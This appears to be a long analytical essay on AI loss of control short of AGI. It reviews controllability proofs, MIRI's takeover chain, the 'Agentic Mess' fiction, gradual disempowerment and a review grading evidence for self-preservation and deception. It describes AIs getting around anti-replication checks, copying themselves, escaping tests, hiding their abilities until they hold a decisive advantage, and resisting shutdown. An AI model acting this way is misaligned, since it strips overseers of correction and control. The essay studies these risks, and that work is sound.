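The argument that an AI can escape control without being AGI is strongest for bounded loss of control, in which people can eventually contain the damage. To lock administrators out of hospital computers for two weeks, an AI only has to beat the people defending those computers for that long. Patients could be harmed in that time even if a better-equipped team could remove the AI afterward. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that AI does not have to surpass people in every field to be hard to control. More limited systems may be enough if people deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions.

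Even a catastrophe that killed 10 million people, Sotala's minimum, would be a limited loss if the survivors could contain it. But these cases support a weaker claim than von Wendt's. If people eventually stop the AI, it has not defeated nearly all their countermeasures, and was uncontrollable only temporarily and for some people.

The collapse objection is much more convincing for strict loss, which is permanent. Extinction is the main example. Because people are spread across the world and live in very different conditions, Sienicki and Sienicki think an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Even AGI might not be enough to cause strict loss. Roman Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) suggests that an AI combining every human skill would outperform any individual, but perhaps not humanity as a whole. Karnofsky gives a reason to doubt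 that strict loss requires any single AI to be superintelligent, but his scenario needs a vast number of human-level AIs acting together.

Kasirzadeh describes how smaller disruptions could build up and weaken society until it could no longer recover. The collapse objection does not apply to this kind of permanent catastrophe, since no AI has to defeat humanity in a decisive conflict. But the catastrophe might not involve an uncontrollable AI, because people might have been able to stop each of the systems that contributed to it.

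Even if strict loss of control requires superintelligence, an AI might escape first and become superintelligent later, as von Wendt expects. The distinction would matter little if the AI became superintelligent within a few days of escaping. An AI that can outdo the best human hackers may well be good at AI research, so it could improve quickly. It would also have a reason to avoid open conflict until almost certain to win.

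Sotala suggests that some AIs might act sooner if several with different goals are under development. Any of them could lose its chance to a more capable rival, so acting early could be its best option even if it would probably fail. A series of failed attempts could do catastrophic damage before people contained them, even if no superintelligence had ever existed.

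## Whether a superintelligence could be controlled, and what danger would remain

If nobody could control any superintelligence, every superintelligence would also be an uncontrollable AI, and the obedient superintelligence among the five test systems could not exist. Some researchers believe control is impossible, though they mean different things by that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the admission "I can't see any way to do that." Only a proof would rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of.

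### Yampolskiy's arguments

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, looked for a proof that would settle whether advanced AI can be controlled. He noted that computer scientists normally find out whether a problem is solvable before investing in it, but that nobody had done so for this one. He agreed that people can fully control a simple program that plays tic-tac-toe, since they can check all its code, but he was interested in the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

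One argument concerns an AI that obeys orders literally and is told, "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it isn't following orders. Yampolskiy modelled this on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). He distinguished it from an order that is merely impossible to carry out, such as drawing a four-sided triangle.

The paradox proves that no system can obey every possible order. A soldier couldn't obey the order "Disobey!" either, but his officers could still lock him up. The most important order for an AI to obey may be "stop", and an AI that accepted only "stop" and "resume" would never face the paradox.

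Yampolskiy also argues that people can't predict everything a superintelligence will do. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and so would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. Control may not require such predictions, since the owner of a chess program can close it at any time without predicting its moves. But the rules of chess also limit that program to a short list of legal moves. Nobody has such a list for a system that acts in the world, so its designers can't be sure they have blocked every harmful action.

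Yampolskiy's broadest argument is that people have to trade safety against control. He writes, "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both." An AI that follows orders exactly will also follow foolish and malicious ones. At the other extreme, an AI could act on what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Yampolskiy objects that these wiser people might be so different from people today that the AI would be serving someone else.

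This conclusion depends on Yampolskiy's standard, which requires 100% certainty of both safety and control. No bridge or hospital meets it. He thinks partial safety is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. That is a reason not to build a superintelligence, but it doesn't prove that nobody could control one. He also allows for a compromise in which people give up some of a system's capability in return for some control. He thinks such a system could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk.

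### The computability argument

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) offered a more formal proof, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually halt (finish) or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every program and input. If there were a checker that could, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the result. It would run forever if the result was "halts" and halt if the result was "runs forever". The checker would be wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

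Alfonseca and colleagues show that predicting harm is at least as hard:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ without affecting the outside world. If $T$ halts, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if $T$ halts, and otherwise it never gets to the harmful step. Therefore

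$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$

4. Anyone with Harm could use it to solve the halting problem for every $T$ and $I$. Since that is impossible, Harm cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They define containment as stopping the machine from acting when, and only when, it would do harm. Doing this perfectly would require Harm, so they conclude that containment is impossible.

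The theorem rules out a perfect checker, but it allows one that sometimes answers "don't know". Such a checker need never be wrong, and its operators can refuse to run any program that gets that answer, although this will block some harmless programs. Designers can make this happen less often by writing programs that are easy to check. For example, if every loop in a program has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, anyone can tell without running the program that it will halt. No method works for all programs, but people only need one that works for the program they want to use.

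The "busy beaver", one of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples, illustrates this. It is the program that writes the most symbols before halting, among all programs of a given size in a very simple language. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the best known program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had determined whether about 40 others would ever halt. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases and proved that the record holder is the five-state busy beaver.

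Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence couldn't help with epidemics or poverty under such restrictions. That may be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness and doesn't follow from the theorem. The proof also doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is. With enough memory, an ordinary phone can run any program, so nobody could build a perfect test for whether a phone program will cause harm. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use phones anyway, but they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

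A harder problem is that nobody knows how to define harm precisely enough for a program to check for it, or how to model the world well enough to predict it. This would be true even if the halting problem were solvable.

### Speed and delegation

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) relies less on mathematics. It defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that such control is essentially unattainable for a superintelligence. If the system resisted, people would have to compete with something faster and better at strategy. Even if it didn't, it would be too fast and complex for them to direct meaningfully. Competition would also push companies and governments to delegate more and more to it.

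To explain the problem of speed, Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than she does. For each hour she spends on a decision, 50 hours pass at the company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company works for 400, or ten 40-hour weeks. Clark (2025), describing the analogy in *Import AI 435*, says the executive's staff develop well-meaning ways to get around her because they can't wait that long. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls the analogy "quite persuasive".

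The chief executive could respond by setting rules instead of approving each decision. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people may make a similar change as automation spreads, depending less on reviewing an AI system's individual actions and more on keeping authority over its objectives, its limits and the procedures for intervening. Shareholders control companies partly in this way, but they depend on auditors and courts that work at about the same speed as the company. A superintelligence would need overseers that could keep up with it, and those would probably be other AIs, which people would also have to control.

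Some controls don't require people to act quickly, such as having a system halt automatically every hour unless someone renews its permission to run. But if the system worked 50 times as fast as a person, pausing it for a ten-minute review would lose as much work as a person does in more than eight hours. A company that skipped these reviews would get ahead of one that did them, which is why Aguirre gives so much weight to competition.

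Aguirre's definition of control is also demanding. If a superintelligence always stopped when told to, but nobody could follow its reasoning, people would lack meaningful control by his standard, even though they could still stop it from doing anything they noticed and disliked.

Aguirre concedes that people might achieve control with formally verified systems, developed with extreme care and made more capable only gradually, but he thinks this would require "a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices". Yudkowsky made a similar concession in 2022. *The Control Problem* quotes him explaining that his long list of obstacles was about what people were on course to solve in time, not about "things that are impossible in principle".

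### Superintelligence without a general agent

Researchers have proposed at least two ways to get most of the benefits of superintelligence without having to control a superintelligent agent.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests providing superintelligent abilities through many separate services. Each service does a particular job, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services do research and development, including on AI, so the technology can keep improving without any system modifying itself. Drexler also separates learning from competence, so developers can train a translator, for example, and then release a version that no longer learns. Together, the services might do everything a superintelligence could, but none would need a goal beyond its current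 job.

This approach gives up a single system that can pursue a broad, long-term goal independently. Someone has to choose the services, connect them and decide what to do with the results. Ordinary software could take over much of that work, but the combination might then behave like an agent, much as a model run in a simple loop does.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose keeping general intelligence but removing agency. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. Their "Scientist AI" would have intelligence, very little ability to act, and no goals. Its world model generates theories that might explain the available data and gives each one a probability. Its inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true. For instance, a doctor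 might ask how likely a drug is to damage a patient's liver.

Several features are supposed to keep the Scientist AI from becoming an agent. It has no memory from one question to the next, so it can't pursue a plan over time. Each question has only one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effect on the world. Users can also ask for a forecast on the assumption that nobody will act on it, which avoids self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote. Finally, the system gives simpler theories a higher initial probability. A theory that needs $k$ extra bits of description to include a hidden goal starts out $2^k$ times less probable, or 1,024 times for ten extra bits.

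These protections apply fully only to an ideal system that calculates the exact probabilities. A real neural network would approximate them, and Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed on how agency might emerge by accident. They expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, so a Scientist AI should become safer as it grows, while they expect agents to become less safe.

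A Scientist AI couldn't run a factory or defend a computer network, because it only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail for agents that can do these things. The guardrail would estimate the probability that a proposed action violates any plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough. The threshold might have to be extremely low. If an agent took a million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

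The main objection to both designs is that competition favours agents. A company whose AI can act immediately will often beat one whose AI has to wait for a person. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals. He says some of these agents would become so involved in power grids and financial systems that people would struggle to deactivate them. Nielsen expects personal assistants, trading systems and military robots to work better with more agency, so developers will have a financial reason to provide it.

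Bengio and colleagues largely agree. They think only global coordination can solve the problem, and hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of the benefits of AI without building agents. They also acknowledge that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing it and reporting the result.

The spread of agents since 2025 supports this objection as a forecast of what people will choose to build. It does not show that a superintelligence has to be an agent, or that nobody could control one.

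### The danger from people in control

Nielsen argues that the basic danger would remain even if a superintelligence did exactly what its owner wanted: "It is not control that fundamentally matters: it's the power conferred." His main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence for help with starting a pandemic. The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a real Japanese cult, tried to bring about an apocalypse. By the mid-1990s, the cult had attracted more than 10,000 recruits, some of them scientists. It killed people with the nerve agent sarin, but its attacks were much less effective than its leaders had hoped.

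Developers can train an AI to refuse such requests, but Nielsen doubts this protection would last. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that someone could retrain an openly available model for a few hundred dollars to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. Armies and intelligence agencies may also want systems with fewer restrictions. Even if one company's superintelligence always refused, someone else could build one that didn't.

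According to Nielsen, the deeper problem is that understanding nature gives people the power to do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine and electronics, but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might discover a "recipe for ruin", meaning a cheap and simple technology that could kill almost everyone. Nobody knows whether one exists, but Nielsen argues that superintelligence would make it much easier to find out.

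He also thinks alignment research can make things worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made ChatGPT much more polite and helped it become extremely popular. ChatGPT's success intensified the race to build more powerful AI. If Nielsen is right, making AI easier to control also makes it easier to sell, which gives society less time to prepare for what people might do with it.

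Letting only a few people use a superintelligence would reduce the risk from cults but increase the risk that those few would seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the second risk. People who want to take over a country have usually needed help from many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, but AI could do their jobs instead. A head of state might replace them with AI systems loyal to no one else. A developer might build secret loyalties into systems that the government and army later adopt. Or a small group might have exclusive access to the best AI for planning, persuasion and hacking.

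In each case, an AI that obeyed its owner perfectly would make the coup easier. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several groups that can restrain one another. An obedient superintelligence like the one among the test systems would lack the training to refuse.

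### Why control still matters

Nielsen's argument shows that control isn't enough, but it may still be necessary. If nobody can stop an AI, a law about who may use it will not help. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that control is not the final objective, but they consider it essential because it helps people examine, restrict and change the work they have delegated. Nielsen says that keeping control might be "helpful and desirable", but he objects that people confuse it with safety, and that concentrating too much on control can make safety worse.

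The remedies for coups are also forms of control, because they give courts, legislatures and other groups some power over an AI instead of leaving it all to the owner. They would help against a superintelligence that obeys a dictator and that no one else can control.

What remains in dispute is partly a question of numbers. Let $U$ mean that people can't control a superintelligence, $C$ that someone can, and $D$ that a catastrophe happens. Then

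$P(D) = P(U) \times P(D \mid U) + P(C) \times P(D \mid C)$

Nobody has reliable figures for these probabilities, but suppose for illustration that the chance of losing control is 40%, and that the chance of catastrophe is 50% without control and 10% with it. The total risk of catastrophe is then 26%. If safety research halves the chance of losing control, the total falls to 18%. But if the same research also speeds up the spread of superintelligence, and so raises the chance of catastrophe with control from 10% to 25%, the total is 30%, which is higher than before the research. Nielsen fears a result like this, while people who work on control expect the benefit to outweigh the added risk.

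### Four combinations

Intelligence and controllability combine in four ways, each with a different main danger. In the table, a system is controllable if someone has a countermeasure that works, even if it has serious drawbacks, so the worm and the grid controller both qualify.

If Yampolskiy or Aguirre is right, the obedient superintelligence should be grouped with the resistant one, at least on the current path of development. Yampolskiy's arguments and the computability theorem rule out perfect control, but people might still have enough control to stop a superintelligence when they needed to. Aguirre's argument is more worrying because it applies to the way companies are building AI now.

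| | Someone can control it | Nobody facing it can control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Not superintelligent** | Worm and grid controller. Main danger: accidents, misuse and dependence | Escaped agents, when their opponents are too weak to remove them. Main danger: serious damage before stronger defenders can contain them |
| **Superintelligent** | Obedient superintelligence. Main danger: what its owner does with its power | Resistant superintelligence. Main danger: permanent loss of control, including human extinction |

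## How the two threat models differ

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, including the conditions each step needs. The threat models for superintelligence and uncontrollable AI can both end with people permanently unable to stop a machine. Because the steps differ, a precaution that prevents one may do nothing about the other.

### From automated research to extinction

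The starkest account of the danger from superintelligence is MIRI's *The Problem* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that has studied the technical side of the question for two decades. Its chain of events runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies build AI that can do AI research as well as the people they employ.
2. That AI designs better AI, which designs better AI still, in the intelligence explosion that Good foresaw in 1965.
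3. The resulting superintelligence pursues a goal nobody intended. Developers can train a model to behave well, but they can't reliably choose or check the goal it ends up with.
4. It appears harmless until it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.
5. It puts the air, water and energy that people live on to other uses, and everyone dies.

The intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement makes the next one quicker or slower to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes $T$ months, and each later doubling takes $f$ times as long as the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

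$T \times \dfrac{1 - f^n}{1 - f}$ months

For illustration, assume the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes $f$ times as long as the one before. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take about four and a half years if $f$ is 0.8. They would take 26 years if $f$ is 1.2 because researchers make the easy discoveries first. MIRI expects rapid acceleration because developers can redesign and copy software far faster than evolution could alter a brain. Someone who thinks good ideas will get scarcer, or that limited computing power will delay experiments, should expect a higher $f$.

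MIRI explains why a superintelligence would resist people by comparing it with Stockfish, the strongest chess program. Stockfish has no feelings about its opponent, but if the opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another way to win. MIRI argues that any AI able to finish long, complicated projects must be similarly persistent, so it would treat people who try to correct it as obstacles. MIRI adds that this "may only be a nuisance when the AI is less intelligent than humans". Von Wendt describes a similar mechanism but thinks it can become deadly sooner.

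MIRI illustrates how such a system could win by comparing it to, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary people, completing almost two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up as much. But it expects a superintelligence to need few of them, because it could rely on planning and simulation as the designers of space probes do. It also expects one to favour tiny machines or microbes that work quickly. How sudden the catastrophe would be therefore depends on how much a superintelligence could work out without experiments, which nobody knows.

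MIRI's leaders still put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act soon. Geoffrey Hinton, whom they quote, has suggested that 10% over 20 years is a reasonable figure to give governments, though his own estimate is more than 50%. These estimates are personal judgements, and nobody has a way to measure the true figure.

### Agents that nobody can clear away

The chain of events for uncontrollable AI starts with less capable systems:

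1. People deploy capable but uneven agents in large numbers and give them broad permissions.
2. Some of the agents act against instructions or copy themselves to other computers.
3. People notice late, or their countermeasures fail.
4. The damage builds up, or spreads from one system to the next, until essential services break down.

*Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed version, in the form of fiction. A small open-source team builds an agent that can rewrite its own instructions and tools, but not its underlying language model. Its goal is to raise its average score on tests such as chess and mathematics problems. The team adds a routine to stop the agent from running copies of itself, tests the agent in a closed environment and then connects it to a network of other people's agents. The agent treats the routine's error message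 as a bug and finds a workaround with help from an outside model. By the time a developer switches off the server, copies of the agent are running elsewhere.

The countermeasures are sensible, but they make the problem worse. Companies scan for the code and delete it, and the trouble subsides for a while. But the copies differ slightly, and the detectors miss some of them, which survive and multiply. By the time companies cut off access to their large models, some agents have already copied smaller models to run on. The agents fight one another for computers, supply chains collapse and cities lose power. None of the agents is AGI at this stage, but they are good at hacking, coordinating and manipulating people.

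The blackouts then start to take computers away from the agents too, so the most powerful agent offers to end the crisis. Desperate people follow its instructions, and the economy recovers. The agent ends up in charge of most of the world's technical infrastructure and is still trying to raise its test score.

Von Wendt and his co-writers say the story is not a prediction. It assumes that open-source agents become a major movement and that no leading laboratory builds AGI first. They also admit they are speculating, without support, about how far an agent could improve itself by rewriting its instructions. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented that the open-source models of the time were not smart enough to start such a process, and von Wendt agreed. The most plausible part of the story is the selection of copies that are hard to find, which requires no plan by any agent because it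 happens when people delete the copies that are easy to find.

*A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)* (2023), the group's next story, is a weaker example of AI escaping control without being AGI, because its AI would count as AGI by many definitions. In the story, set in 2026, a company develops an assistant that beats the average person on every accepted intelligence test and experts on most of them. The safety team gets four weeks to prove that the assistant is deceptive, and fails. The assistant asks permission before it acts, but its advice is so good that people stop questioning it. The finance chief admits to sending emails it has written without always knowing who will receive them. A year after the launch, the directors are figureheads. The developers also come to rely on the assistant to design its successors.

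### Losing control without an opponent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI resisting them. It says economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions can't function without people, and even a dictator needs soldiers. As of 2025, workers' pay had made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending about 70%.

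If AI did the work instead of people, firms that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. Governments would raise their money from AI profits. They might then resemble states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Voters could demand a share of the profits, but that would leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed them. All of this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its operator asked.

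Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay comfortable but have less and less influence. This could look like success, with the economy growing and crime falling. In the absolute kind, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. The researchers think that this could end in extinction and that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for preventing it.

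The argument is convincing about incentives but less convincing that the change would be permanent. People would probably have years to notice it, and could use their votes and property to resist while they still had them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals.

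This route requires machines that can replace people in almost every role, but it does not require superintelligence. A single system that could do this would be AGI by most definitions, though many specialised systems might together have the same effect without any of them being AGI.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh classifies existential risks from AI by how the catastrophe unfolds. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Suppose a country could survive a blackout of up to ten days, but cyberattacks, unemployment and mistrust shorten that limit by half a day each year. A six-day blackout now would be an ordinary emergency, but one nine years from now would cause a collapse.

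Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040. Fabricated news has made public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that governments are too overwhelmed to stop.

An accumulative catastrophe need not involve an uncontrollable AI, but a decisive one could involve an uncontrollable AI that isn't superintelligent. Kasirzadeh notes that some researchers think extreme but narrow abilities would be enough for a decisive catastrophe. *Agentic Mess* combines both patterns, since the damage builds up until one agent takes over.

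One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites Covid-19 as a local crisis that became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but the world recovered, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both assume that AI keeps progressing while people lose power. This assumption is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh, because a society with failing electricity grids and markets may be unable to keep building data centres. In the relative disempowerment that Kulveit's group describes, the economy is thriving, so it could easily pay for more AI.

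### Six points of comparison

The table compares the three routes to losing control.

| | Superintelligence | Uncontrollable agents | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability needed | Far beyond the best people | Enough hacking, copying or persuasion to beat the defenders | Good enough to replace people in most roles |
| Earliest date | Within a year or two of 2025, at the earliest MIRI thought possible | Early steps are possible now | Could begin now, but would probably take many years |
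| Warning signs | Possibly none, if the system hides its abilities | Failed escapes, unexplained copies, outages | Falling share of income going to workers; more decisions made by AI |
| Number of systems | One, or many copies with the same goal | Many, often competing | Very many, and all may be obedient |
| Chance of recovery | Almost none once the system acts | Good at first, but worse as agents adapt | Good at first, but worse as people lose influence |
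| Worst outcome | Extinction | Collapse of essential services, or extinction if an agent becomes far more capable | Permanent disempowerment, possibly extinction |

The two threat models differ less in their timing than in the abilities they assume. MIRI wrote in 2025 that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. The researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, gave a 40% chance that between 2030 and 2040 people would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that led to extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Agents have since escaped from test environments, which is an early step in von Wendt's chain of events.

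Warning signs may be the most important difference in practice. If weaker agents try to escape and fail, people can learn from the failures before a stronger one succeeds. MIRI is less hopeful because the first AIs to attempt something dangerous, such as deceiving their testers, tend to be bad at it, which leads some observers to dismiss the danger too soon.

Even agents well below superintelligence may give less warning than the table suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

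### Where the chains join

The two chains of events converge if an escaped agent improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, as von Wendt expects. In *Paths to failure*, O'Connell, von Wendt and colleagues go further with their "singleton attractor hypothesis", which is that a world with several competing AIs, or with people using AI to dominate others, is unstable and will eventually have one dominant AI. They argue that an AI whose intelligence can keep growing could acquire any skill its rivals have, so it would gain nothing by cooperating with them.

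The hypothesis assumes that intelligence has no practical limit, and that the leading AI can pull ahead before its rivals combine against it. The group also cites as evidence that humans wiped out all other hominid species. But people did not then unite under a single ruler, so the comparison supports only part of the hypothesis.

It is also unclear how far an escaped agent could improve. Better software around a model can greatly improve its performance, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But training a much stronger model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which would be hard to use secretly. An agent spread across ordinary office computers might therefore reach a limit that an agent loose inside an AI laboratory would not.

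If an escaped agent can become superintelligent, containing it is a race. Suppose people take $c$ days on average to contain it, and it needs $s$ days on average to become superintelligent. If each event has a constant chance of happening per day, the probability that the agent wins is

$P = \dfrac{c}{c + s}$

For example, if an escaped agent takes 300 days on average to become superintelligent and containment takes 30, the agent has about a 9% chance of becoming superintelligent before it is contained. With ten independent escapes, the chance that at least one agent does so is about 61%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a record of contained escapes might be less reassuring than it seems. If escaped agents can't get the computing power they need, however, the probability is close to zero no matter how many escape.

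Some precautions would help with both threats. MIRI wants governments to create an "off switch" for advanced AI by tracking the chips it needs, restricting work on it to monitored sites and deciding in advance who can order a shutdown. MIRI says this could also help with lesser mishaps, such as AIs that get stuck in loops and slow down the internet. But shutting down large data centres would not remove copies of an AI from scattered home and office computers.

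### Where risk classifications put loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside reliability problems such as faulty code, and its definition of loss of control does not require AGI. It classes threats to human autonomy as a systemic risk, and so separates escaped agents from the kind of dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The word "malfunction" is slightly misleading, because an agent that evades its overseers may be working very well towards the wrong goal.

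Google DeepMind has no separate category for loss of control. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues divide risks into four groups:

- **Misuse:** a person uses AI to cause harm.
- **Misalignment:** an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intentions.
- **Mistakes:** an AI causes harm without knowing it.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from interactions among many people and systems, with no single one at fault.

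In Shah and colleagues' classification, an agent that resists shutdown would come under misalignment, and gradual disempowerment would be a structural risk. They treat all four of their categories as risks from AGI, and mainly have in mind systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. The classification therefore does not separate loss of control from AGI risk.

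*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate category. It describes the risk as unintentional and involving many agents, and lists the competence required as "variable", so the risk does not depend on AGI. Because no single system is responsible, the paper recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

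The news site Transformer takes the opposite view. In *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, it argues that AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks without being general, but that loss of control relies on AGI. It doesn't explain why. It also expects the first society-wide dangers to come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". If that area were hacking, such a system might be able to escape a poorly defended enclosure.

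### Sceptics about superintelligence

Some people who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon still worry about control. Gary Marcus, who disputed claims that Astra was AGI, wrote in 2023 that large language models had little to do with superintelligence. But in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he warned about "mediocre AI" that was unreliable, widely used and connected to other software. He argued that power matters more than intelligence, and that power is often a matter of access.

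Marcus agrees with von Wendt that AI can be dangerous without being AGI, and wrote that "the real issue is control". But he was mainly concerned about errors and criminals, not AI that resists its operators. An off switch would help with an unreliable program if its operators noticed the problem in time, but von Wendt is worried about a program that could stop them from using the switch.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject superintelligence as a guide to policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They argue that an AI's intelligence does not automatically give it power, because people can decide what it is allowed to do. They treat control as a serious practical problem and recommend familiar measures such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic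 cut-offs. They expect businesses to have good reason to adopt these measures, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable.

Some models can now do several days of a programmer's work, so "mediocre" no longer describes them well, although they remain unreliable at many ordinary tasks. Their rapid improvement also makes MIRI's first step, automated AI research, more plausible than in 2023. Marcus was right that access would become a problem, as people now connect agents to their files, browsers and messages.

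Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary precautions looks less justified now that agents have escaped from tests run by leading AI companies, which had the expertise and motive to contain them. They could reply that the escapes did not lead to a lasting loss of control, and that they recommend measures like tighter permissions and better isolation. But their expectation that society will adopt AI slowly is much more reassuring about gradual disempowerment than about escaped agents. Much of the economy has to adopt AI before people become dependent on it, whereas an escaped agent needs only enough badly defended computers to run on.

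## What experiments and incidents show

Until 2026, nearly all the evidence on whether existing agents could escape and keep running came from laboratory experiments. Uuk and colleagues reviewed those experiments in a paper published in October 2026. By then, agents from four leading AI companies had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

### Grading the experiments

Uuk and colleagues used published threat models to identify eight properties that would help an AI system escape control. They then chose 19 studies that tested for these properties, and graded their evidence on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to. For example, recognising a test question doesn't prove that a model knows it is being tested, because it may only remember the question from training. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property,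 and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

Three of the researchers independently graded each study as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on each kind of validity, and the majority grade was used. A grade of "insufficient" on any kind of validity made the study's evidence speculative. Otherwise, a study with at least two "reasonable" grades counted as strong evidence, and the rest as weak. Strong evidence for a property made it "highly plausible" and weak evidence made it "weakly plausible", while evidence against it made it "highly" or "weakly implausible". The researchers combined the studies of each property into a verdict and worked out how it might change with stricter or more lenient raters.

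| Property | Meaning | Studies | Verdict | Stricter raters | More lenient raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning, acting and using tools independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing an unintended goal that fitted the training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
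| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting errors in the reward | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
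| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to achieve something | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

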